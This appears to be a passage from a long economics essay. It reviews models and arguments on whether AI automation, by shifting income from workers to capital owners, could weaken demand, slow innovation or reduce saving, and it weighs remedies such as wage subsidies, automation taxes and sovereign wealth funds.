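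The result changes if an AI company charges each household $300 for its help, so that each household saves only $100. The brokers' spending falls by $360,000, and the households' spending rises by $90,000. If the AI company and its shareholders spend or invest 20% of their $300,000, that adds $60,000. The town's spending then falls by $210,000 unless somebody borrows and spends the difference. Shearing acknowledges this risk. He says that if a few technology firms made excess profits and tried to save them, demand would fall and unemployment would rise. In that case, he would have the government tax the profits and spend the money.

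So a lot depends on who keeps the savings from AI. Citrini's budget example has the same gap. The company cuts payroll by $30 million and spends $15 million more on AI, but Citrini doesn't trace where the remaining $15 million goes. If competition is strong, customers get it through lower prices. Citrini describes fierce price competition among software and delivery companies, so many customers in its scenario should be getting richer.

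### Cowen's reply

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, goes further than Shearing. In his Marginal Revolution post *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, he answers with a flat no, even for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly any mental work a person can.

Cowen first considers whether people would hold on to their money if AI made prices fall quickly. He thinks they would still spend, because the new products would be so good and because they would expect to have plenty later, when one more purchase would mean less to them than it does now. He claims that even people who lost their jobs would keep spending, for example on better vegetable seeds for the garden. But this shows only that spending would not fall to zero, since a product manager who buys seeds instead of a holiday has still cut her spending.

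The next mechanism is the Pigou effect, named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. When prices fall, the money people already hold buys more, so they feel richer and spend more. If the product manager has $200,000 in the bank and prices fall by 20%, her savings buy what $250,000 used to buy.

The effect is probably small. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, cites a standard estimate that each extra dollar of stock market wealth raises consumption by about two cents a year. At that rate, her extra $50,000 of buying power would add about $1,000 a year to her spending, but she has lost $135,000 of salary. Much of the money in banks is also somebody else's debt. When prices fall, depositors get richer but borrowers get poorer, because they still owe the same number of dollars. The effect works fully only for money that no private borrower has to pay back, such as cash.

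Cowen also argues that if the Federal Reserve creates money, people will want to invest it, some of them in AI. This would fail only if the opportunities for both investment and consumption were miserable, which is hard to imagine during a technological boom. This is a good reply to Citrini's remark that rate cuts cannot restore the product manager's job, because rate cuts do not need to restore that job to keep total spending up. But falling prices make the central bank's work harder. If the interest rate is zero and prices fall by 5% a year, borrowers face a real rate of 5%.

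Cowen's last argument is that the owners of AI companies cannot earn billions unless somebody buys what AI produces, so prices must settle at a level where most people can afford a lot of it. He is right that AI companies cannot get rich while nobody buys anything. But it does not follow that most people would be the buyers, who could instead be other companies or a small number of rich people. Cowen does not promise that everyone would be happy with the distribution, but he holds that Say's law applies once prices have adjusted.

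### Output that nobody buys

Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, says that Ghost GDP, as Citrini defines it, does not exist, because every dollar of output is somebody's income. Unsold goods, like the chairs in the workshop, can count towards GDP, but most AI output cannot be stored. If a data centre could answer a million questions today but nobody asks any, its unused capacity adds nothing to GDP.

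Replacing office staff does not raise GDP by itself either. Suppose a bank replaces 10,000 clerks with AI and sells the same services at the same prices. GDP counts what the bank sells to its customers, not the internal work done by clerks or AI, so it stays the same. The money that paid the clerks now goes to profits and AI suppliers. Ghost GDP makes sense only as a claim about who receives the income and how much of it they spend.

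Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the trading firm's strategist Frank Flight, uses the national accounts to make a different argument against Citrini, that output cannot rise while total spending collapses because the two are equal. This is true, but in Citrini's recession output falls along with spending, which is consistent with the accounts.

Albrecht also argues that spending on data centres would absorb whatever capital owners save, but the size of those savings is a problem for this argument. In Citrini's scenario, the labour share falls from 56% to 46% in four years. If workers spend 85% of their income and capital owners 15%, as Chen assumes, consumption drops by 7% of GDP, or about $2.3 trillion a year in today's US economy. Chen admits that 15% is too low, but with 35% the drop is still about $1.6 trillion.

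Citadel Securities puts AI investment in 2026 at $650 billion, roughly the same as Citrini's figures of $600–800 billion a year for 2027. Investment would have to rise by 2.5 to 3.5 times the current AI budget, or governments would have to fill the gap. Flight believes that demand would collapse lastingly only if machines replaced nearly all labour. On these numbers, a smaller shift in income could cause serious trouble if nothing else changed.

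### How quickly prices, wages and interest rates would have to move

A household that stops paying a broker has the extra money at once, but several other steps in the reply take time. In the scenario, the recession comes only about 18 months after the first layoffs.

Wages have to fall before displaced workers find other jobs. Albrecht's argument for this step uses *comparative advantage*, the principle that people should do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. AI gives up 10 units of coding for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only one, so total output is higher if people provide the care. As long as the supply of AI is limited, this guarantees people work at some wage, but not necessarily one that covers a mortgage.

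Prices also have to fall, and Chen lists three obstacles: companies with little competition may keep their savings as profit, households spend much of their money on things like housing and healthcare that AI may not make cheaper, and debts do not shrink when prices do. Debt is the most serious obstacle. If prices and wages both fall by 20%, a worker whose pay drops from $10,000 to $8,000 a month can buy as much food as before, but her $3,000 mortgage payment now takes 37.5% of her pay instead of 30%. So the fall in prices that is supposed to stop the spiral also makes debts harder to repay when wages fall with it.

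Krugman rejects the scenario but allows for one exception of this type. AI could cause a recession if the people and firms it hurt had so much debt that they cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He sees no evidence that they have that much debt.

Chen estimates that central banks can respond within weeks or months, but that new government payments take one to three years to arrive. The next section covers models in which wages are slow to fall and interest rates reach their lower limit.

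The speed of AI adoption therefore matters more than any other assumption in the scenario. Flight expects the cost of computing to slow adoption. If companies tried to automate all office work at once, demand for chips would push up the price of AI until people were cheaper for some tasks. In the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, the Chicago economist Anil Kashyap objects that large organisations cannot reorganise as fast as Citrini assumes. Slower layoffs would give wages, prices and policy more time to adjust.

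### What a written scenario can show

Bloch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, copied the format and date of Citrini's memo and started from the same abundance of machine intelligence, but in his version unemployment in June 2028 is 3.1%. Both stories read smoothly, so a reader cannot choose between them by how plausible each event seems. They differ in their assumptions about prices and spending. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complains that Citrini has no explicit model, so nobody can check what it assumes about the economy.

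Detail also makes a story feel more likely, when it should make it feel less likely. If a scenario requires five events, each with a 70% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is about 17%. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about the development of superhuman AI, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) accept that being concrete means depicting only one of many possible futures.

Scenarios are more useful for finding weak points. Between April 2025 and May 2026 the research organisation RAND ran 26 games in which officials, business leaders and researchers responded to an imagined AI crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players in nearly every game warned that job losses could outpace unemployment systems and retraining, and adds that the US tax system is poorly suited to an economy with fewer wages. Citrini's account of falling tax receipts is useful in the same way, because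 it shows how much tax revenue depends on wages, whether or not the crash comes.

Citrini's scenario includes dates, so it can also be checked against published data. The scenario has US job openings falling below 5.5 million in October 2026. Thorn (2026), in *Economic Update, July 2, 2026*, reports 7.6 million openings in May and unemployment of 4.2% in June. To match the scenario, openings would have had to fall by more than a quarter in the five months after May.

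## Models in which automation takes income from people who spend it

Like Chen, several economists have put the worry behind Citrini's story into equations, which lets readers check the size of the effect and the assumptions that produce it. Their models all depend on workers spending a larger share of their income than owners do. When automation turns wages into profits, firms therefore sell less unless somebody borrows and spends what the owners save.

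### Imas's formula

When someone on the island of fish and coconuts invents nets that fish by themselves, the fishers move to the coconut groves. Fish gets cheaper, and the workers may be better off than before. Output collapses only when someone also invents an automatic harvester, because the workers then have no other job to go to. Imas thinks advanced AI could differ from earlier machines in this way. Phone operators who lost their jobs in the twentieth century could look for work in other industries, but AI might automate most industries at about the same time.

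He then replaces the island with a formula:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is the part of household spending that doesn't depend on income, and it rises when prices fall. The average propensity to consume is the average of workers' and owners' propensities, weighted by each group's share of income.

In Imas's example, before AI, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of an extra dollar, while owners receive the rest and spend 20 cents. On average, people spend 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 of an extra dollar. Baseline consumption is 38. That spending becomes income, and people spend 62% of it, or 23.6. This becomes income in turn, and the process repeats until total income reaches 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100.

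AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. The average propensity to consume drops to 0.235, because nearly all income now goes to people who spend a fifth of it. Imas assumes, based on the history of lighting, that households already have most of what they want, so cheaper goods raise baseline consumption only from 38 to 40. Output is 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52, which is roughly half its earlier level even though the economy could produce far more than before.

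Baseline consumption of about 76.5 would have kept output at 100. So the collapse depends on households responding to a 30% price cut by raising this part of their spending by 5% when they would have needed to double it. With his other numbers unchanged, the formula also gives the labour share at which output starts to shrink:

| Baseline consumption after AI | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
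|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | no level |

Imas doubts that advanced AI would shrink the economy, though he expects weak demand to pull growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. One reason is that he expects automation to be gradual and people to keep an advantage in work that needs physical presence or trust, so the labour share would fall by less than in his example. But under the formula, even a small fall can shrink output. If baseline consumption rises only to 40, a fall in the labour share from 60% to 55% cuts output to about 96.

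His other reasons are better. People have always found new things to want, and AI might offer rich owners life extension or virtual worlds. If owners spent 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20, output in the example would stay at 100 even with a labour share of 5%. New products would also give savers something to invest in. Governments would probably act before the economy shrank, for example by expanding social insurance or shortening the working week.

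### The same savings, invested

In the simple formula, the money that owners save adds nothing to demand. Imas says he made this assumption to isolate the effect of moving income, then relaxes it by letting firms invest.

Suppose firms invest 15 of the 100 units of output before AI. After the labour share collapses, they would have to invest more than 50 to keep output at 100. Interest rates would need to fall a long way to make that worthwhile, and if they reach a floor first, output drops until people save no more than firms want to invest. Imas puts the new level at about 37, even lower than in the version without investment, because firms with weak sales build fewer machines and the people who make machines lose income too. That figure follows if baseline consumption stays at 23 and firms go on investing 15% of output, since 23 ÷ (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) is about 37.

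He considers an investment share above 50% unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear, but growth models need a share of about that size to produce explosive growth. If firms did invest the 53.5 units that households leave unspent, and capital were worth 1.5 years of output, the earlier formula with 5% depreciation gives growth of about 31% a year. With capital worth three years of output, which is Imas's figure, growth would still be about 13%. So with the same household incomes and spending habits, the economy could shrink by almost two thirds or grow explosively, depending on whether firms expect to sell what the new machines would make.

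### Fornaro and Wolf's slump and boom

Fornaro and Wolf add a central bank and ask what it would have to do. In their model, 90% of households are workers who spend all their wages, and the other 10% own all the capital and earn no wages. The owners value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer, which fits research on the saving of the richest 1% of Americans.

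In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms automate every task that machines can do, and the share of tasks that machines do equals the share of income that goes to owners. When AI raises the share of automated tasks from 40% to 43%, the labour share falls from 60% to 57%. Fornaro and Wolf choose the productivity of machines so that potential output eventually rises by 10%. They call these values highly speculative and place them between the economist Daron Acemoglu's pessimistic estimate, that AI will add about 1% to output over a decade, and much more optimistic ones.

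Suppose first that the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed. Workers spend all their wages, so spending by owners and firms has to equal the rest of output, which goes to capital. At a fixed interest rate, that spending depends only on how much capital earns, so capital's earnings can't change. They were 40% of an output of 100, or 40. Capital's share is now 43%, so the new output is 40 ÷ 0.43, or about 93.

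Output ends up 7% lower, although the technology has improved. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53 and owners still receive 40, so owners as a group gain nothing from automation. Firms that expect weak sales don't build the extra machines either, so capacity rises by less than 1% instead of 10%. With these numbers, Fornaro and Wolf's formula puts employment about 13% below full employment. Imas's formula gives a result of similar size, with output dropping by about 5% if the labour share falls by three points and baseline consumption doesn't change.

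Now suppose the central bank moves its rate as needed to keep everyone employed. Output rises by 10% over time, roughly as Cowen would expect. In the early years, much of the output goes into new machines. Workers' consumption falls, because their share of income has dropped and productivity has barely improved. Later they receive 57% of 110, or about 63, up from 60 at the start.

This boom is a 10% gain spread over many years, far less than growth of 30% a year. The model helps with the smaller question of how much the response of spending matters. In it, a three-point fall in the labour share and a passive central bank are together enough to turn a 10% gain into a 7% loss.

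### Why cutting interest rates may not be enough

Inflation is the central bank's first difficulty. When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at any given wage, so wages have to fall relative to prices to keep everyone employed. If the whole change came at once, before firms had built any new machines, real wages would have to fall by about 4%, leaving a worker on $1,000 a week with the buying power of about $956. Employers rarely cut cash wages, so prices would have to rise instead. Fornaro and Wolf spread automation over several years, which makes the inflation milder. Inflation then becomes slightly low once there are enough new machines to raise productivity.

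Kevin Warsh, then a possible next chairman of the Federal Reserve, expressed a common view when he argued that AI would push prices down by making firms more productive. Fornaro and Wolf agree that productivity has this effect, but find that the fall in demand for workers can outweigh it for a while. A central bank that refused to allow any extra inflation would have to keep interest rates high early on, and employment would drop. The result is an unusual mix of fast productivity growth, rising prices and a weak job market.

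Automation first raises the natural rate, the interest rate that keeps everyone employed, because firms want to borrow for new machines. Once the machines are built, workers' weaker spending pulls the natural rate below where it began, and the zero lower bound can become a problem.

In the main simulation the natural rate stays well above zero, but the 5.5% rate used there is the return on owning businesses. Central banks set the return on safe bonds, which is much lower. Fornaro and Wolf therefore rerun the model with a bond rate about five points lower, starting at roughly 0.5%. After some years the natural rate falls below zero, the central bank can't cut its rate that far, and the economy is stuck with unemployment and weak investment. They assume the central bank can't push the real rate below zero, which makes this trap easier to fall into. If people expected inflation of 2%, a central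 bank could cut its nominal rate to zero and get a real rate of −2%.

They also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research. They admit that this could raise demand, because firms would invest more and owners would spend more if they expected to be much richer. So the model is of little use for understanding an economy in which investors already expect explosive growth.

### Weak demand and the growth rate

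In Fornaro and Wolf's model, weak demand lowers output once, and the loss then stops growing. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (2018), weak demand can slow growth itself. Gries and Naudé, who wrote it, wanted to explain why wages and productivity were stagnating in rich countries while AI was improving quickly.

Gries and Naudé drop the usual assumption that savings automatically become investment. In their model, only wage earners consume, not the people who own financial assets or supply the AI. Companies invest to launch new products, and the number of launches that succeed depends on total spending. When AI easily replaces workers, the wage share falls, consumption weakens, and fewer launches succeed. Growth slows because it depends on new products.

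AI also adds directly to what the economy can produce. In most cases, growth still speeds up, though by less than the technology would allow. The loss of demand can make GDP shrink only if AI and workers are almost perfect substitutes.

Gries and Naudé's result depends heavily on the extreme assumption that owners never consume anything. Their model also has no mechanism that raises investment when savings accumulate. They show that weak demand could restrain growth for a long time if nothing replaced workers' spending, but the main dispute is whether something would.

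The economist Narcis Mitu has since named the general idea in *Distributional Absorption Threshold of AI-Induced Productivity* (2026), which defines the threshold as the point beyond which gains from AI no longer bring proportionate increases in most households' buying power and consumption. A longer review, *Artificial Intelligence, Labour Income and Effective Demand* (2026), does not claim that any economy has reached it.

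### Why firms would automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms would automate even if they could foresee that automation by everyone would leave owners no richer.

Suppose an industry has seven identical firms and the paper's illustrative values apply. A worker costs $100 a day, and AI does the same task for $30, so replacing her saves $70. She recovers 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, which leaves her $70 a day poorer. She would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that replaced her saves $70 and loses $5, while its rivals lose the other $30. Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on others an externality.

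Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily, from nothing for the easiest task to $100 a day for the hardest. Each firm automates the 65% of its tasks for which this cost is below $65. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. Both owners and workers would then be better off.

A firm that knows all this would still automate 65%, because that is its best choice whatever its rivals do. An agreement to automate less would be hard to keep, since every member gains by breaking it and can't see how much the others have automated. A partial agreement would bring only part of the benefit. If four of the seven firms acted together, each of them would automate 50%.

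Firms lose the most from automating when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose there are seven firms, a worker costs $100 a day, and AI costs $80 and is free to install. A firm that automates a task saves $20 and loses only $5 of its own sales, so all seven automate everything. Each firm then loses $35 of sales per task and ends up $15 per task worse off than if nobody had automated.

More competition widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them as a group, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and automate the right amount. The gap also widens when AI produces more per task. Each firm then automates further to take customers from its rivals, but when they all do this, none of them gains any. Falling wages narrow the gap without closing it. At a wage of $50, with the other values unchanged,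 firms would automate 17.5% of tasks, when 2.5% would be best for them as a group.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not show that output would shrink. In their basic model, a task produces the same amount whether a person or an AI does it, and the price falls until everything is sold. When workers have less to spend, firms get less money for the same quantity of goods, which hurts profits, but the economy still uses its full capacity. They also acknowledge that when AI raises output, lower prices make customers better off than their money-based measure suggests.

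The model covers one industry, so it doesn't show what happens to the money elsewhere. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. If they spent half their profits there, the externality in the first example would disappear. In the June 2026 revision, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept a broader form of this objection. They agree that if interest rates can fall freely, somebody else borrows and spends what the owners save, and there is no case for correcting the firms' decisions. They now defend intervention only where rates can't fall far enough or displaced workers can't borrow.

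As a test, they suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs. An ordinary model of competition would struggle to explain that pattern, but they say AI has not yet displaced enough workers for the test.

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a later model, lets firms use AI either to replace workers or to help them. Which choice is more profitable depends on how much spending other firms' wages support, so automation can become the better choice because firms expect one another to automate. These firms might escape that outcome by coordinating, whereas the firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model would break any agreement they made.

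### How each model treats savings

| Model | What happens to the income that owners do not consume | Result of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Imas, basic formula | nothing; it drops out of spending | output falls by 48% |
| Imas, with investment | firms invest only as much as weak sales justify | output falls by about 63% |
| Fornaro and Wolf, fixed interest rate | firms invest no more than before | output falls by 7% |
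| Fornaro and Wolf, full employment | interest rates move until investment and owners' consumption take it up | output rises by 10% |
| Gries and Naudé | it pays only for new products that find buyers | growth is slower than it could be, and may turn negative |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | it leaves the industry | output is unchanged, and prices and profits fall |

The first two rows use different shocks from the next two, so the sizes are not comparable. But the only row in which savings can return fully to spending is the one with a clear boom.

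History gives some evidence on which treatment is more realistic. Chen's figures imply that the US labour share fell from about 69% in 1960 to 56% recently. By Imas's formula, a fall of that size would cut output by more than a fifth if nothing else changed. But the US economy grew several times larger, so other spending must have replaced what workers lost. Falling interest rates may have supported some of that spending. Fornaro and Wolf cite research by Sophia Cho and John Williams, who found that the natural interest rate and the labour share tend to move together.

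This is encouraging, but the fall took six decades, and AI might produce one of the same size much faster. The US central bank's rate also reached zero in 2008 and again in 2020, so the adjustment that helped in the past may have less room next time.

### Three remedies

Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies, in which the government pays part of firms' wage bills and taxes the owners of capital to cover the cost. The subsidies make labour cheaper for firms, which restrains inflation, and give workers more to spend. In their example, a 5% subsidy would bring the labour share back from 57% to 60%, which would keep output close to its starting level if the interest rate and investment were both fixed. A cut in taxes on wages would have the same effect. In an economy already at full employment, however, the extra consumption would force the central bank to raise rates, and firms would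 invest less.

A wage subsidy becomes less useful as people do less of the work. By the same arithmetic, lifting the labour share from 5% to 57%, as Imas's example would require, takes a subsidy of about 91% of wages. Firms would then hire people for many tasks that AI could do more cheaply. Fornaro and Wolf avoid this problem by assuming a small subsidy.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating it imposes on rival firms. In the seven-firm example, the tax would be $30 a day. The gain from automating a task would drop from $65 to $35, and firms would stop automating at 35% of tasks. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers then found better jobs, the loss of sales would shrink, and so would the tax.

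A tax on automation would be difficult to collect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that an AI has no salary to tax, and that a tax on paid access to outside models could encourage companies to build their own. Firms that only use AI as a tool probably wouldn't build one, because of the cost. Companies might also move automated work abroad. The larger problem is that the tax slows automation. In Fornaro and Wolf's full-employment case, workers eventually gain from automation, so a tax would mostly delay that gain.

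Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that would pay every citizen a dividend. Alaska and the United Arab Emirates already have sovereign wealth funds. He would not let people sell their stakes, because someone who sold in an emergency could end up with neither wages nor capital. A fund can support spending without making automation more expensive, and it works even if nobody has a job.

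To give back the three points of income that workers lose in Fornaro and Wolf's example, a fund would have to own about 7% of the country's capital, assuming that people spend dividends as readily as wages. In Imas's example, it would have to own about 55%. Alaska and the Emirates built their funds from oil money. A country without a similar windfall would have to buy shares with tax revenue or require companies to hand them over, and either could discourage the investment that Imas wants to protect.

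Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a proportional tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still wants to maximize that profit. This would make profits a good source of money for dividends, but the model covers only one period, so it can't include investors who respond to the tax by building less.

They also find that a universal basic income would not correct the externality, because firms would automate just as much as before. This finding concerns only firms' decisions, and they accept that a basic income would support spending. They also accept that their ranking of policies reverses if AI comes to do all work better than people. In that case no automation is excessive, so the tax has nothing to correct, and a basic income paid out of profits becomes the main remedy.

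## Models in which saving or innovation falters after automation

Growth can weaken over decades even if the economy sells everything it makes and never falls into a slump. In one model, companies stop paying for new technology because they expect too few customers for the results. In another, wages fall so far that young workers can't save enough to maintain the country's stock of machines.

### Too few customers to reward innovation

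Rungcharoenkitkul built a growth model in which AI can take over a rising share of the tasks required for production. *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of the Bank for International Settlements' annual report, uses the model to compare four possible futures.

The model has two types of household, workers and capital owners, who spend different shares of any extra income. Companies pay for the next innovation, which might be a new product or an AI system that takes over another task, as long as expected profits cover the cost. Economists call this rule a free-entry condition. A company that looks ahead considers what customers will spend over the whole life of the product, so strong sales today are not enough to justify the investment.

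Automation moves income away from workers, who spend it on goods and services, and into further investment in AI. Nothing has to go unsold, because investors can buy what consumers don't. But the consumer market shrinks relative to the economy, and companies that expect this may decide that automating the next task isn't worth the money.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and consumers buy 80 of them. A company can pay 3 units for an innovation that will earn it 0.5% of consumer spending each year for ten years. The innovation would earn 0.4 a year, or 4 in total, so it is profitable. If automation pushes consumer spending down to 50, the innovation would earn only 2.5, less than it costs, and the company drops the project. Even with spending at 80, it would drop the project if rivals copied the product after five years or something better replaced it by then. BIS lists the same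 influences (reliance on consumers, competition and obsolescence) as the unknowns that decide where interest rates would end up.

A smaller share for consumers is not enough by itself to stop innovation. If output doubled to 200 and consumers bought half of it, they would buy 100, which is more than before, and the innovation would earn 5. The company would then give up only if the cost had also risen, for example by doubling to 6 along with the economy. So a bottleneck requires total consumer spending to fall or the cost of innovation to rise almost as fast as the economy grows. Innovation might well get more expensive, since new ideas tend to become harder to find, but AI that does research could also make it much cheaper.

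To make the model resemble today's economy, BIS matches the starting labour share and natural interest rate to data, and uses standard estimates of productivity growth, profit margins and how long an innovation stays profitable. It then varies how much work AI can do and how far innovation depends on consumer spending.

| Scenario | Growth of output | Labour share | Natural interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
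| Business as usual | stays at 2% a year | higher than with a bottleneck | stays at its level before AI |
| Bounded productivity boost | rises permanently by a fixed amount | higher than with a bottleneck | rises |
| Transformative AI | keeps accelerating | falls towards zero | rises |
| Demand bottleneck | rises, then drops below 2% | lower than in the first two rows, higher than with transformative AI | rises, then drops below its level before AI |

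Even the bounded boost would be unusual. BIS notes that trend growth has not shifted permanently since the Industrial Revolution. The chart of these growth paths runs to 2060 and its scale stops at 5% a year, so it gives no date for 30% growth.

In the bottleneck scenario, the economy at first grows faster than it would have without AI, then more slowly, because automation stalls and the spending that used to reward innovation has shrunk. The early years resemble the transformative scenario, since growth and the natural interest rate rise in both. We therefore could not tell from a few good years which path the economy was on.

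Trammell and Korinek argue that growth can start to accelerate once AI becomes a close enough substitute for workers. BIS points out that their framework assumes consumer demand keeps pace with supply. In a demand bottleneck, people may still save plenty, but firms stop improving the machines because they don't expect to profit from better ones.

The BIS scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. The bottleneck appears when the modeller makes innovation depend heavily on consumers, and economists don't know how strong that dependence would be in an economy full of AI. The model is still useful because it shows that economists would need to measure this dependence.

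### Old code and new coders

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) reaches a gloomier result because of a shortage of saving. In its model, people live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each. They work in the first, live on their savings in the second, and leave nothing to their children, so only what young workers save from their wages can pay for the next generation's machines.

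In Benzell and colleagues' model, the economy produces two things, corn and prayer. Corn stands for everything machines can produce, and making it requires capital and software code. Prayer stands for personal services that only people can provide, such as therapy and coaching. High-tech workers can write code or provide prayer, while low-tech workers can only provide prayer.

At first, code becomes useless after one period. Then a breakthrough like the silicon chip lets 70% of it survive into the next, roughly what happens if a company has to replace 1% of its code every year. Coders' work now lasts longer, so their pay rises. More people become coders, the young save more, and the economy booms.

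Over time, the old code accumulates and leaves less work for new coders. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff says that they are competing with dead coders. His example is chess, where nobody has needed a better program to beat humans since IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. The redundant coders go back to offering prayers, and the larger supply lowers the price of prayers by 43%. Everyone's wages fall as well.

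The young still save the same fraction of their pay, but they are paid less. They also use part of their savings to buy the rights to old code from its owners, which adds no machines. As a result, the capital stock shrinks.

| Change from the starting point | Young save 20% of earnings | Young save 85% of earnings |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
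| Capital in the long run | −65% | −35.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Interest rate in the long run | +110.2% | +78.0% |

The 4.2% loss in the low-saving run combines a large fall in corn output with a large rise in prayer output. If capital and code count equally in making corn, 65% less capital and 50% more code cut corn output by about 28%, the fall Benzell and colleagues report. Prayer output rises by 27%. Households spend half their money on each, so the two changes nearly cancel out.

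The fall in national income understates the harm to workers, whose wages drop by a quarter. It also doesn't reflect a transfer between generations. People who are young when the breakthrough arrives gain the equivalent of 14.2% in lifetime welfare, while those born in the long run lose 16.5%.

When the young save 85% of their earnings, wages still end slightly below where they began, but higher interest on savings more than makes up for the loss. That saving rate is unrealistic, because people in this model who value consumption equally in youth and old age would save only half of their earnings. To save 85%, they must value consumption in old age almost six times as much as consumption in youth. A 20% saving rate implies that they value consumption in youth four times as much as consumption in old age.

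National income can also fall in the long run when the saving rate is high. In another simulation, the young save 70% and the two types of worker need each other to provide prayer. Low-tech wages end 10.8% higher and high-tech wages 18.1% lower, yet both groups are better off in the long run. Benzell and colleagues then repeat the simulation but let households shift their spending toward corn, the machine-made good, as technology improves, so that it takes three quarters of their spending instead of half. National income ends 30.3% lower and capital 85.8% lower. The extra demand for corn draws more people into coding, which leaves more old code for workers to compete with later. People also eat corn that they would otherwise have invested, and lower demand for prayer reduces wages there.

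Technology that makes current coders more productive has the opposite effect and benefits everyone. The slump also disappears if code can fully replace capital, since extra code then doesn't reduce what a new coder can earn. So the result depends on progress that makes past work last longer and compete with present work, and on capital remaining necessary.

### Why nobody saves more when interest rates double

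The interest rate more than doubles in the low-saving run because capital has become so scarce. People in the model don't respond by saving more, as one would expect them to, because the formula for their preferences makes them save a fixed fraction of their earnings at any interest rate. If savers responded even moderately, capital would fall less.

Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that the slump would not occur in a model with one household that lives forever, or equivalently with parents who care about their descendants as much as themselves. A shortage of capital would raise interest rates, and that household would immediately save more. But they argue that the evidence against this kind of altruism is very strong. As further evidence, Kotlikoff points to the large public debts and environmental damage that older generations in rich countries are leaving their heirs.

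But families can pass on some capital without being perfectly altruistic, and many rich people leave fortunes. The truth is probably between the two models, which may differ enough to change the sign of the long-run effect.

The simulated changes are also slow. National income peaks one period, or about 35 years, after the breakthrough, so the 7.8% gain adds only 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Losing 65% of the capital takes six periods, or around two centuries. The model describes a slow technological change and its aftermath, so we can't use it to infer how an economy would behave at 30% growth.

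A newer overlapping-generations model, *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026), can produce a shortage of experienced workers instead. It assumes that junior jobs teach the skills needed for senior ones. If AI is only just good enough to replace juniors, fewer people pursue careers that depend on experience, and output eventually falls because there are too few experienced workers. If AI is much better than juniors, output and welfare rise. Predictions of explosive growth assume very good automation, which is the second case.

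### Too little consumption or too little saving

In both the BIS scenario and *Robots Are Us*, automation reduces workers' wages. The lost wages go to different people in each, so the BIS scenario ends with too little consumption and *Robots Are Us* with too little saving.

Suppose a worker would have spent $80 of a $100 wage and saved $20. If automation sends the $100 to a retired owner who spends all of it, consumption rises by $20 and saving falls by $20. If the $100 goes to a rich investor who spends $35, consumption falls by $45 and saving rises by the same amount. Total consumption and saving would stay the same if retired owners received about $69 of every $100 and rich investors received the other $31.

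So an economy can't have both problems at full strength at once, although it might have one after the other. Anyone who cites both models as evidence that automation will shrink the economy therefore has to say which type of owner will receive the money.

Interest rates would help distinguish a shortage of saving from a demand bottleneck. A shortage of saving makes capital scarce and keeps rates permanently high, as in the simulation where they more than double. In a demand bottleneck, rates rise at first and then fall below their old level, so the two cases would look similar early on.

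I expect too little consumption to be the greater danger, because rich people own most financial wealth and save a lot of their income.

Kotlikoff says that ownership of code is highly concentrated and acknowledges that some owners may have more than they can spend before they die. Such owners are more like the investor in the example than like the retired owner.

A shortage of saving could still limit the size of a boom. Growth of 30% a year requires investing a much larger share of output than today, unless machines become far more productive per dollar. An economy that saved slightly less than it does now might keep growing but never come near that rate.

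### Owners who save in the workers' place

The most direct reply to *Robots Are Us* is that the owners of machines could pay for the next machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when this would be enough. They treat AI as artificial labour, which does the work of people but can be owned and built by investors, like machines. Workers, owners of capital and owners of artificial labour each save a fixed share of their income.

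Suppose output is 100, and maintaining the machines and advancing automation takes 20 of investment a year. Workers receive 60 and save 10%, which is 6. Owners receive 40 and save 40%, which is 16. The owners can't cover the 20 alone, so automation still relies on workers' savings. If workers' income drops to 40, owners receive 60 and save 24, so automation can continue even if workers save nothing.

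Edhan and Hellman call this condition automation breakaway. An economy can reach it even if automation reduces output. If output in the example fell to 95 and owners still received 60% of it, they would save 22.8, which is above 20. But the required investment also rises as automation advances, so the owners' extra saving has to cover the increase each time.

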